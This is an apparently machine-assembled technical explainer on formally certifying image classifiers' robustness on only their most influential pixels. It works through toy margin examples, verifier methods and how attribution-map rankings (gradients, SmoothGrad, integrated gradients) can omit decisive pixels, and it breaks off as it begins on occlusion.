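# Certifying an image classifier's robustness on its most influential pixels

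## What is a robustness certificate, and why limit it to some pixels?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 through 9 or a set of road signs. Small changes to the image can change the classifier's answer, even when they are too slight for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one particular image, no change within stated limits will change the answer. These proofs tend to get harder as more pixels are allowed to change, and a photograph has many pixels. Some researchers therefore estimate which pixels influence the classifier most, and prove robustness only against changes to those.

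### Scores, margins and certificates

The network turns the pixel values into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. As long as the margin is positive, the prediction does not switch to that rival. A digit classifier has nine rival classes for each image, so there are nine margins.

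An adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an image for which the classifier's prediction is different. The change is usually limited by a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest amount any single pixel value may move up or down. The allowed images form a geometric box containing every combination of pixel values within ε of the originals. The box has one dimension per pixel value, so it has 784 dimensions for a 28-by-28 greyscale digit and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph with three values per pixel. Testing sample images from the box can reveal an adversarial example but cannot rule one out, because there are too many combinations to try them all.

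A full certificate does rule it out. It is a proof that every margin stays positive everywhere in the box. In symbols, with x the original image, y its predicted class and f the scores:

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every rival j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a claim. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives it three possible outputs: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always proves or refutes the claim given enough time. Soundness is essential, because a sound verifier's proofs are reliable even if many of its other results are inconclusive.

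*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference in an experiment with VGG19, a large photograph classifier. The researchers took a picture of a bell pepper, applied 98% of a known adversarial change, and checked whether the network still recognised a pepper throughout a very narrow range around that point. Their approximate method, which is sound but incomplete, returned "unknown" after 64 seconds. Their exact method took 68 seconds and showed that the network was not robust there, producing counterexamples that included a pepper the network labels a strawberry.

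### A verifier at work on two pixels

Neural networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A toy network is enough to show what a verifier does with them. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, and a budget of 1, so that x₁ may lie anywhere from 4 to 6 and x₂ anywhere from 3 to 5. The network has two classes:

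score of A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 6) + 0.4

score of B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

On the original image A scores 3.4 and B scores 1. The prediction is A, with a margin of 2.4.

The way to check the whole box with the least computation is to push intervals through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 6 lies between 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 and 6 + 5 − 6 = 5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 4 − 5 = −1 and 6 − 3 = 3, and the ReLU cuts this to the interval from 0 to 3. So A scores between 1.4 and 5.4, and B between 0 and 3. These intervals overlap, and the guaranteed margin is only 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, so the verifier cannot certify the image.

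But no image in the box has a margin of −1.6, because A reaches its lowest score when x₁ is 4 and B reaches its highest when x₁ is 6. Interval arithmetic bounds each score separately, without requiring both to come from the same image.

Linear bounds repair much of this. For each quantity in the network, the verifier now keeps a linear function of the pixels that provably lies below it over the whole box, and another that lies above. The first ReLU is easy: its input is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and A's score is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 5.6. The second is what specialists call unstable, meaning that its input can be negative or positive depending on the image. No single linear function matches it. The verifier instead draws a straight line over the bend, from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3, which gives

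score of B ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75.

Subtracting this from A's score leaves a margin of at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 6.35. This bound is smallest at x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3, where it equals −0.1, which is far better than −1.6 but still not a proof. CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that later verifiers build on, carry bounds of this kind through every layer of a real network.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the unstable ReLU into its two cases. Where x₁ is at least x₂, B's score is x₁ − x₂, so the margin is 2x₂ − 5.6, which is at least 0.4 because x₂ is at least 3. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, B's score is zero, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 5.6, which is at least 1.4. The margin is positive in both cases, so the full certificate holds. In a real network, the verifier repeatedly computes a bound for a case, discards the case if the bound is positive, and splits another ReLU if it is not, while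 also searching for a counterexample. The verifier is complete if it can continue until no unstable ReLU is left.

### Why more free pixels cost more

Each free pixel widens the range of every weighted sum it enters. If pixel i has weight wᵢ in a sum, freeing it extends the range by ε|wᵢ| on each side, and freeing other pixels never offsets this. Wider ranges include zero more often, so more ReLUs become unstable, and the straight line bounding each unstable ReLU from above lies further from the true function. In the toy network the worst gap is 0.75, and doubling the range in both directions would double it. The wider ranges then feed into the next layer, where they widen the ranges and loosen the bounds again.

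Splitting removes the looseness but takes more time. With N unstable ReLUs, there can be up to 2^N cases to check, which is more than a million for N = 20. Good bounds discard most of them early, but this isn't guaranteed.

Tran and colleagues used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, to measure how certification changes with the number of pixels allowed to vary. They darkened every pixel brighter than a threshold almost to black, leaving each a small range of possible values. Lowering the threshold raised the average number of these free pixels from 15 to 25. On their medium-sized network, at the widest range they tried, the share of 100 images that DeepPoly could certify fell from 65% to 38%, while its running time rose from about 1,200 to 3,100 seconds. Some of that fall may reflect a real loss of robustness, since freeing more pixels can create adversarial examples. But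 their own tighter method certified 99% of the images with 15 free pixels and 88% with 25. Both methods are sound, so DeepPoly missed at least 34 robust images in the first case and at least 50 in the second, which shows that its looseness grew with the number of pixels.

They concluded that the size of the input set affects a verifier's performance more than anything else, and that every method they knew of, including their own, could handle large networks only for small input sets. Memory is also a limit, since they estimated that 100 splits in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 would require an approximate method to store about 2.4 gigabytes for the next layer alone. Six years later, in *NNV3*, the current version of the same group's tool, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) still describe exact analysis as exponential in the number of unstable activations. For the hardest problems, they fall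 back on sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

Better engineering will not remove the worst case, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every instance would give a fast way to solve every problem in the large class NP, and nobody knows such a method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built from 3-SAT, the puzzle of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause lists three conditions and holds if at least one is met. The test set turns each puzzle into a ReLU network with one input per variable, ranging from 0 to 1. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs are true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The second output is above zero whenever any input is neither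 exactly 0 nor exactly 1. Finding an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most zero is therefore the same task as solving the puzzle, so a complete verifier can also solve 3-SAT.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easier instances. For example, four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

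The same competition best shows the current scale of verification. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and all entrants run on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, many of which do not involve images. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for three of the photograph benchmarks.

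| Benchmark | Network parameters | Free pixel values | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The first two rows understate what the tools can do, because the benchmark's designers had already removed images that basic linear bounds could certify. The last row includes proofs for a network of 138 million parameters, with every pixel of a full-sized photograph allowed to change. Eighteen instances are few, but they show that full certificates are sometimes possible for large images.

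They do not show that such certificates can be obtained reliably. Verification can fail even on networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. On six such networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test images despite a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and on the worst of the six it failed for 14% of images. Results are even less predictable with ordinary training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed and all reached about 99.4% accuracy. With five minutes per image, the average share of images certified was 82% at a budget of 0.006, 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008. At the middle budget, the standard deviation between the ten networks was 29 percentage points. The number of pixels a verifier can handle therefore depends, sometimes heavily,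 on the budget and the network's particular weights.

Soundness is a property of the mathematics, but the programs that implement it have bugs and rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the verifier in fourth place, and one for the winner.

### Certifying only the influential pixels

If certification takes more computation as the number of free pixels grows, an obvious remedy is to free fewer of them. To choose which ones, the proposal borrows from another field, the study of why a network made a particular decision.

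An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives every pixel a score for how much it influences the classifier's output on one image. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the margin changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. In the toy network, a small increase in x₁ raises A's and B's scores by the same amount, so the margin does not change and x₁ gets a score of 0. A small increase in x₂ raises A's score and lowers B's, so the margin grows by twice the increase and x₂ gets a score of 2. Other methods compute influence differently, but all of them give each pixel a number, so the pixels can be ranked.

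The proposal is then short. Rank the pixels, keep the top k as the influential set S, let only those vary within the budget, hold the rest at their original values, and run the verifier. Success yields a restricted certificate:

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every rival j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for pixels i in S and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all others.

Restricting changes to the pixels in S doesn't require modifying the verifier. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban include the set of changeable pixels in their definition of the basic verifier query, and each pixel outside S gets an interval containing only its original value. The ViTaX method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and ranks pixels by their sensitivity towards one chosen rival class.

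On the toy image with k = 1, S contains only x₂, and x₁ stays at 5. The first ReLU's input now lies between 2 and 4 and the second's between 0 and 2, so the second ReLU is no longer unstable. A scores at least 2.4 and B at most 2. Plain interval arithmetic, which fell 1.6 short of a proof when both pixels could vary, now proves a margin of at least 0.4 without linear bounds or splitting.

The proposal has two motives. First, Wang and colleagues stress that formal verification is computationally demanding and that users should apply it where it matters most. Second, a guarantee about the pixels on which the decision depends may be more useful to a user than one about the background. Their example is a stop sign that a car must not mistake for a 60 kph sign. They want to prove that the network still scores "stop" above "60 kph" even if the pixels most relevant to that confusion change by up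 to ε.

Tractability alone is no reason to pick influential pixels. In the toy network, interval arithmetic gives the same bound, 0.4, for the same amount of work whether x₁ or x₂ is free to vary. But changing x₁ alone within the budget leaves the true margin at 2.4, so there is no danger to rule out, while changing x₂ alone can lower it to 0.4. The case for choosing x₂ rests entirely on the second motive, and so on the attribution map being right about which pixels matter, which the verifier does not check.

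## What does a certificate on selected pixels prove, and what does it leave open?

A proof about the pixels in S holds even if the attribution map used to select them is inaccurate. But the map's accuracy determines how much a user can conclude from that proof about changes to pixels outside S.

### One definition for all three certificates

Number the pixels 1 to n and call the whole collection P. For any set A of pixels, let B(A) contain every image that differs from the original only at pixels in A, and by at most ε at each of them:

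B(A) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for i in A, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i not in A }.

Let Cert(A) stand for the claim that every margin stays positive throughout B(A). The full certificate is Cert(P) and the restricted certificate is Cert(S). The complement certificate, Cert(P∖S), applies when the influential pixels keep their original values and only the pixels outside S, written P∖S, vary.

Researchers who study formal explanations of classifiers use other names for the same claims. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, call a set of pixels X a weak abductive explanation if no allowed change to the pixels outside X alters the decision, which is Cert(P∖X). Several algorithms search for small sets like this. A set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if changing only the pixels in Y, within the budget, can alter the decision, so Cert(Y) is false.

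Cert(A) covers every rival class, but the stop-sign proof that Wang and colleagues describe covers only the 60 kph sign. The same changes could still lead the classifier to label the stop sign "no passing". The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee may not extend to other classes when the decision boundaries are close together. To obtain Cert(S), a user would have to repeat the proof for each rival class with the same S.

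### Which certificate implies which

An image in B(T) differs from the original only at pixels in T, and by at most ε. If T is a subset of S, those pixels are also in S, so the image belongs to B(S). A margin that is positive throughout B(S) is therefore also positive throughout B(T).

Cert(S) therefore implies Cert(T) for every subset T of S, without another run of the verifier. A certificate on 20 pixels covers more than a million subsets. It also covers every smaller budget, because shrinking ε only removes images from the box. By the same argument, an adversarial example that changes only pixels in T rules out Cert(S) for every set S that contains T.

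Both S and P∖S are subsets of P, so the full certificate implies the restricted and the complement certificates.

These implications hold between the claims, but an incomplete verifier's results need not follow them. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, note that their approximate verifier is not monotone in the budget, so it can succeed at one budget and fail at a smaller one. That failure is harmless because the proof at the larger budget also covers the smaller one. But a failure without a counterexample leaves robustness undecided for both S and its subsets.

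### Two partial certificates do not add up to a full one

The reverse implication fails even for a very simple classifier. Take four pixels and one rival class, and let a, b, c and d be the changes to the pixels, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the margin is

margin = 2 + 1.0a + 0.6b + 0.4c + 0.3d.

Lowering any pixel lowers the margin, so the worst case for a set is to move all its pixels to −1.

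| Pixels free to change | Largest loss of margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| c, d | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| a, b, d | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| a, b, c | 2.0 | 0 |
| a, b, c, d | 2.3 | −0.3 |

With S = {a, b}, the restricted certificate holds with 0.4 to spare and the complement certificate with 1.3, yet the decision flips if all four pixels change together. Changes inside and outside S reduce the same original margin of 2, but each certificate accounts for only one of these reductions.

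If the verifier reports the two worst margins instead of just "proved", the user can catch the problem here. Both margins include the original margin of 2, so the user can add them and subtract it once to get 0.4 + 1.3 − 2 = −0.3. This works only because the pixels' effects are additive in this example, which is generally not true in a neural network.

The certified budget also depends on the set of selected pixels. In this example, the restricted certificate holds for every budget below 1.25, but the full certificate holds only below about 0.87. Someone who quotes 1.25 as the robustness of the image overstates it by 44%.

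The table also shows that a complement certificate does not single out the most influential pixels. The smallest set that can reduce the margin to zero is {a, b, c}, and the definition requires a margin above zero. Holding any one of those three pixels fixed is enough to protect the decision from the other pixels. Fixing c works even though it ranks third, but fixing d does not. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, in general, the minimal sets that protect the decision when held fixed are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one pixel with every minimal set able to flip the decision.

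In a small trained network, too, robustness on some features did not extend to a larger set. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban analysed a classifier of breast tumours with nine input features and a budget of 0.6. Their verifier proved the decision robust when features 1 to 5 and 8 could vary, but found a counterexample when feature 7 could vary as well.

### When the top k pixels cover every k pixels

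On its own, a restricted certificate covers only changes to S and its subsets. It covers much more if two further conditions hold.

The first condition is additivity. Write δᵢ for the change at pixel i, and suppose that each pixel contributes to the margin regardless of what the others do:

margin = m₀ + g₁(δ₁) + g₂(δ₂) + … + gₙ(δₙ), with gᵢ(0) = 0.

Let cᵢ be the largest drop in the margin that pixel i alone can cause within the budget. It is never negative, because leaving the pixel unchanged gives a drop of zero. An attacker can choose the worst value for each pixel separately, so the worst margin over a set A of pixels is m₀ minus the sum of cᵢ over the pixels in A.

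The second condition is that the attribution map ranks pixels by exactly these reductions in the margin. S then contains the k pixels with the largest reductions, so no other set of k or fewer pixels has a larger total. If the margin stays positive when the pixels in S are perturbed, it also stays positive for every other set of that size or smaller.

In the example, the six pairs of pixels have total costs of 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The pair {a, b} has the highest total, so a certificate on it shows that every pair is safe. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28-by-28 image (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*), and under these conditions one proof would cover all of them.

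Even when pixels' effects add, the top k pixels for one rival class may not be the top k for another, because each rival has its own margin and a pixel can lower those margins by different amounts. The argument therefore needs a ranking and a proof for each rival. How much a pixel can lower a margin also depends on how far it can move in the harmful direction. If darkening a pixel would lower the margin but the pixel is already black, changing it cannot lower the margin, however steep the gradient. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) accounts for this by computing each pixel's contribution from its own permitted range.

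The additivity argument remains rigorous for the linear lower bounds that verifiers compute for a neural network's margin, although the true margin is not additive. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that when any t pixels may change, the exact minimum of a linear function depends only on the t most harmful contributions. A verifier can therefore bound the effect of every set of t pixels at once, and few-pixel verifiers build on this result.

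The two-pixel toy network from earlier had a linear lower bound of 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 6.35, which equals 1.9 at the original image, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4. If each pixel can change by at most 1, changing x₁ lowers the bound by at most 0.25, and changing x₂ lowers it by at most 1.75. Changing one pixel therefore leaves a margin of at least 1.9 − 1.75 = 0.15, so neither pixel can flip the decision alone. When both could change, the bound fell to −0.1.

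This reasoning needs a linear bound that holds for every image the attacker could produce. The bound in the toy network qualifies because the verifier computed it over the whole box. In an ordinary restricted run, the verifier computes the bound only over B(S), so it may not hold if a pixel outside S changes.

### Pixels that act together

In a nonlinear network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the values of others. Adding a single ReLU to the four-pixel example is enough to break the argument:

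margin = 2 + 1.0a + 0.6b + 0.4c + 0.3d − 2·ReLU(−c − d − 1).

If only one of c and d falls to −1 while the other stays at 0, the ReLU's input is zero and the new term has no effect. Each pixel, changed alone, therefore lowers the margin by as much as before, the gradient at the original image is unchanged, and the ranking is still a, b, c, d. The certificate on {a, b} still holds, with a worst-case margin of 0.4. But if c and d both fall to −1, the ReLU outputs 1 and the margin drops to 2 − 0.7 − 2 = −0.7. The two lowest-ranked pixels together flip the decision, even though the ranking of individual effects is accurate.

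When pixels' effects overlap, a certificate on the top-ranked pixels can also miss a more damaging set of the same size. Suppose the original margin is 1.2, and that changing pixel a can lower it by at most 1.0 and changing pixel b by at most 0.6. Changing both lowers it by at most 1.0, because b adds nothing once a has changed. A third pixel, c, can lower the margin by 0.4 independently of both. The top two pixels, a and b, can be certified because they leave a margin of at least 0.2, but changing a and c together can lower it to −0.2, which changes the prediction.

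The restricted certificate remains valid in both examples, because the verifier lets all the pixels in S change at once and so accounts for every interaction among them. The examples show that robustness on S doesn't guarantee robustness on other sets of pixels.

Better scores cannot fully repair this as long as each pixel gets only one number. For example, suppose a function multiplies two inputs that both start at zero. Switching on either input alone changes nothing, but switching on both raises the output to 1. Scores that match the single changes must both be zero, so they cannot add up to 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the error of per-feature scores when the function is a sum of such products. In the paper's calculations, the bound grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. However, the bound adds up the errors over all subsets,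 whose number doubles with each feature, so its growth does not show that scores get worse for a typical subset. The paper also proves that scores for groups of features can reach zero error if the groups match the products.

Their theorem concerns simple polynomials, but there is also evidence of interactions in image classifiers. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), by a different group from the ViTaX team, studied the individual pixel changes that make up an adversarial example. It scored each change by its Shapley value, the average difference the change makes when added to every possible group of the others. It then compared the score of a group treated as a unit with the sum of its members' scores, and used the difference to find clusters of changes that work together. In one illustration, two changed pixels contribute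 little directly but help form a curve that makes the network misclassify the image. The study shows that interactions contribute to real attacks, but not how often pixels outside the top k can flip a decision by themselves.

The ViTaX paper acknowledges this problem, and its plans for future work include finding features that do not rank highly individually but together bring an image close to the decision boundary.

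### What a user has to assume

A restricted certificate covers a threat if the threat changes only pixels in S and the certificate's budget is large enough to include those changes. Drawing conclusions about pixels outside S also requires assumptions about the ranking and about interactions.

**The attacker or the noise changes only pixels in S.** A known sensor defect can meet this condition, because S can include the pixels that the camera's operator knows are faulty. A sticker at a fixed location can too. Fischer and colleagues define a patch attack at given coordinates as one where pixels inside a square can take any value and pixels outside it keep their original values. In both cases, though, the threat determines S, so a certificate on the most influential pixels helps only if the defect or sticker lies entirely among them.

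A certificate on selected pixels does not cover an attacker who can choose where to alter the image. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), which gives stickers on road signs as a practical example, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) both let the attacker put a square patch anywhere in the image. *MRCert* (2026) defines the threat over a set of permitted regions. If the verifier treats each position separately, covering every position of a 2-by-2 patch on a 28-by-28 digit takes 729 restricted certificates, by Fischer and colleagues' count.

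A certificate on selected pixels also doesn't cover everyday blur and sensor noise, which affect the whole picture. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a small amount of blur made a network label a Persian cat as a toy poodle.

The ranking plausibly reflects each pixel's worst-case effect when errors are tiny, such as when a sensor reads each pixel one grey level too high or too low. If no ReLU switches on or off within the small box of allowed inputs, the margin is exactly linear in that box, and the size of a pixel's gradient multiplied by the budget gives the most that pixel can lower the margin.

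It is much less plausible for defects that replace a pixel's value. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) describes tests with one to five randomly placed faulty pixels. On MNIST digits, dead pixels had little effect because most of the background is already black, but hot pixels, which read far too bright, lowered accuracy by roughly 45%. A background pixel has the same gradient in both cases, so ranking pixels by gradient size cannot separate the harmless defect from the damaging one. Average results also don't establish the worst case. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) found that dead pixels had limited effects on object detectors, but a certificate has to hold for the most damaging position and value.

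**Interactions with excluded pixels are negligible.** This assumption nearly holds for a fixed sticker photographed in steady light, provided that the rest of the image changes by only a grey level or so. The excluded pixels then have little room to strengthen the sticker's effect, and a verifier can test this by allowing them small changes too. The assumption is implausible for an attacker who optimises the whole image at once and can therefore search for combinations that individual scores miss. Even without interactions, the effects of excluded pixels can add up and flip the decision, as c and d helped to do in the first version of the four-pixel example.

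**The budget ε suits the selected pixels S.** A small ε is reasonable for a faulty pixel if calibration has shown how far its readings can stray, but for a sticker or a dead pixel, ε must span the entire range of pixel values. *KS(conf)* (2018), which tests whether a classifier is operating outside its intended conditions, simulates dead pixels as pure black or pure white, and Fischer and colleagues let pixels inside a patch take any value.

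A larger budget can also change which pixels are able to flip the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with two inputs that both start at 1 and can range from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.5, the decision flips only if both inputs change, so a certificate restricted to either one is valid. At a budget of 1, changing either input alone can flip the decision.

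## How are the influential pixels ranked?

For certification, the ideal ranking would order pixels by cᵢ, the largest drop in the margin that pixel i alone can cause within the budget. An attribution map only estimates cᵢ. Researchers developed most attribution methods to show people which parts of a picture a network responds to, so the methods measure slightly different things. Those differences determine which pixels a restricted certificate leaves out.

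### The gradient at the original image

Write m for the margin against one rival class. The simplest score for pixel i is the size of the margin's slope at the original image x:

score(i) = |∂m/∂xᵢ|.

One backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives the derivative of the margin with respect to every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this idea to a large photograph classifier, but differentiated the score of a single class instead of a margin. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is roughly linear close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. A large gradient also marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This is nearly what a certificate needs, as long as the linear approximation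 holds across the whole box.

A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient. Simonyan and colleagues score the pixel by the gradient that is largest in absolute value, which can produce the wrong order for certification. For example, a pixel with gradients (3, 0, 0) ranks above one with (2, 2, 2). But if every colour value may change by up to ε, changing the first pixel can lower a linear margin by only 3ε, while changing the second can lower it by 6ε. The sum of the absolute values is therefore a better score. Adding the gradients before taking the absolute value is worse still, because (2, −2, 0) then cancels to zero. Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by treating each colour value as a separate feature, so their influential set can include a pixel's red value without its blue one.

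Signs need similar care. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. For MNIST digits, which are always white, they considered the sign informative. A certificate doesn't need a convention of this kind, because each pixel's permitted range settles the matter. If pixel i can darken by r⁻ and brighten by r⁺, a linear margin can fall by

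max(r⁻ · ∂m/∂xᵢ, −r⁺ · ∂m/∂xᵢ).

Another common score multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, xᵢ · ∂f_y/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero, which usually means black. The score therefore reflects that one change, regardless of which changes the perturbation budget allows. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel whose value is already zero always scores zero, so if a classifier correctly recognised a black ball on a white background, the map would never highlight the ball.

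On handwritten digits, ranking pixels by gradient times input excludes the whole black background. When Wang and colleagues mapped the pixels most relevant to confusing a 4 with a 9, their method highlighted the gap at the top of the 4, where an extra stroke would close the loop. Those pixels are black, so gradient times input would rank them last.

### Why the rival's score is the wrong thing to differentiate

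To find the pixels that could turn the predicted class into a particular rival, it may seem natural to differentiate the rival's score. ViTaX does this, ranking features by |∂f_t/∂xᵢ|, where t is the rival that the user has chosen. But a pixel that raises the rival's score may raise the predicted class's score just as much. Take two pixels, p and q, with these gradients:

| | Pixel p | Pixel q |
|---|---|---|
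| Predicted class | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Rival class | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 0 | −0.8 |

Ranking pixels by their influence on a single class's score can miss pixels that affect the decision. Suppose the maps for the predicted class and its rival both rank pixel p above pixel q, with values of 1.0 and 0.4 in the rival's map. Changing p moves both scores equally, so the margin between them stays the same, but raising q by 1 lowers the margin by 0.8. If the margin starts at 0.5 and the perturbation budget is 1, a certificate on p alone holds trivially, even though changing q alone can flip the decision.

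The remedy is to differentiate the margin directly, which takes only one backward pass. The margin's gradient is the predicted class's gradient minus the rival's, and the subtraction has to come before the absolute values. Subtracting the absolute maps gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for p and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for q, so the pixel that matters scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues subtract one class's map from another's to see which parts of a photograph support a cat and which a dog. However, they first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so the result is no longer the gradient of the margin.

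How often this matters in practice depends on how similar the two classes' maps are. A test in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives reason to worry. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative signals, produced almost the same map for the cat as for the dog in a photograph of both.

### Decisive pixels with zero gradient

Differentiating the margin does not help if the margin is flat at the original image and falls steeply further away. Let a and b be changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that

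margin = 1 + 0.5a − 4·max(0, b − 0.6).

At the original image, a and b are both 0, and the margin is 1. The margin's gradient is 0.5 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b, because the second term stays at zero until b passes 0.6. With k = 1, the ranking selects a. The verifier proves that the margin never falls below 0.5 when only a varies, and issues a correct restricted certificate. But setting b to 1 and leaving a at 0 gives a margin of 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6.

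Whether the gradient ranks the pixels correctly depends on the budget. Up to a budget of about 0.69, pixel a can reduce the margin more than pixel b, as the gradient indicates. Above that, b can reduce it more, and from 0.85 it can remove the whole margin by itself. A ranking that ignores the budget cannot reflect this change in order.

**SmoothGrad** looks beyond the original image by averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of it:

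score(i) = (1/n) · Σ ∂m/∂xᵢ (x + noise).

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad because gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. In the example, if b can range from −1 to 1, 20% noise pushes it past 0.6 in only about 7% of the copies. The average gradient for b is then about −0.27, so a still ranks first. The order changes only when the noise exceeds about 26%.

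The noise level recommended for clear pictures is therefore not tied to the budget and can be far too large. Le and Cao certified digits at budgets of 0.006 to 0.008, and noise of 10% would average over images far outside those boxes. Some copies also fall outside the range of valid pixel values, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a source of noise in the resulting maps. Drawing the copies uniformly from the certificate's box solves both problems. In the example, b then exceeds 0.6 in a fifth of the copies, its average gradient is −0.8, and it ranks first.

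Gradients can still cancel when averaged. If a margin contains the term −2|b|, its gradient with respect to b is +2 when b is negative and −2 when b is positive, so the average is about zero even though moving b away from zero in either direction lowers the margin. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) includes VarGrad among the methods it compares. VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients instead of their mean, so it would detect b, but it would give zero to any pixel whose gradient is constant, including a.

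**Integrated gradients** accumulate the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the original:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to handle flat regions like the one above. Its example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but has a gradient of zero at 2. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up to the difference between the output on the original image and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

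The result depends on the baseline. In the example, a baseline of −1 for b gives a path from −1 to 0, where the gradient is always zero, so b scores 0. A baseline of +1 gives a path from 1 to 0. The gradient is −4 on the 40% of this path that lies above 0.6, so its average is −1.6, and multiplying by 0 − 1 gives a score of 1.6. If −1 stands for black and +1 for white, the black baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for object recognition gives the decisive pixel a score of 0.

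The edges of the budget, x + ε and x − ε, are more natural baselines for certification. If the pixels' effects are additive, a pixel's score from x + ε equals the drop in margin caused by raising that pixel by ε, and its score from x − ε equals the drop caused by lowering it by ε. The larger score is 0.5 for a and 1.6 for b. It equals the true cᵢ whenever the pixel does the most damage at one end of its range. In a network where pixels interact, the two paths cover only one diagonal of the box, so the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct.

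DeepLIFT, the method presented in *Not Just a Black Box*, also compares the image with a chosen reference and depends on that reference in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains that DeepLIFT propagates differences in activation instead of gradients, so it can give a pixel a nonzero score where the gradient is zero, and that it needs only one backward pass.

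Agreement between two attribution maps is weak evidence that both are right, because the methods behind them may compute the same thing. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that some gradient-based methods are equivalent under certain conditions. For example, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient times input if the network has no bias terms.

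### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Occlusion replaces part of the image and measures what happens:

score(region) = m(x) − m(x with the region replaced).

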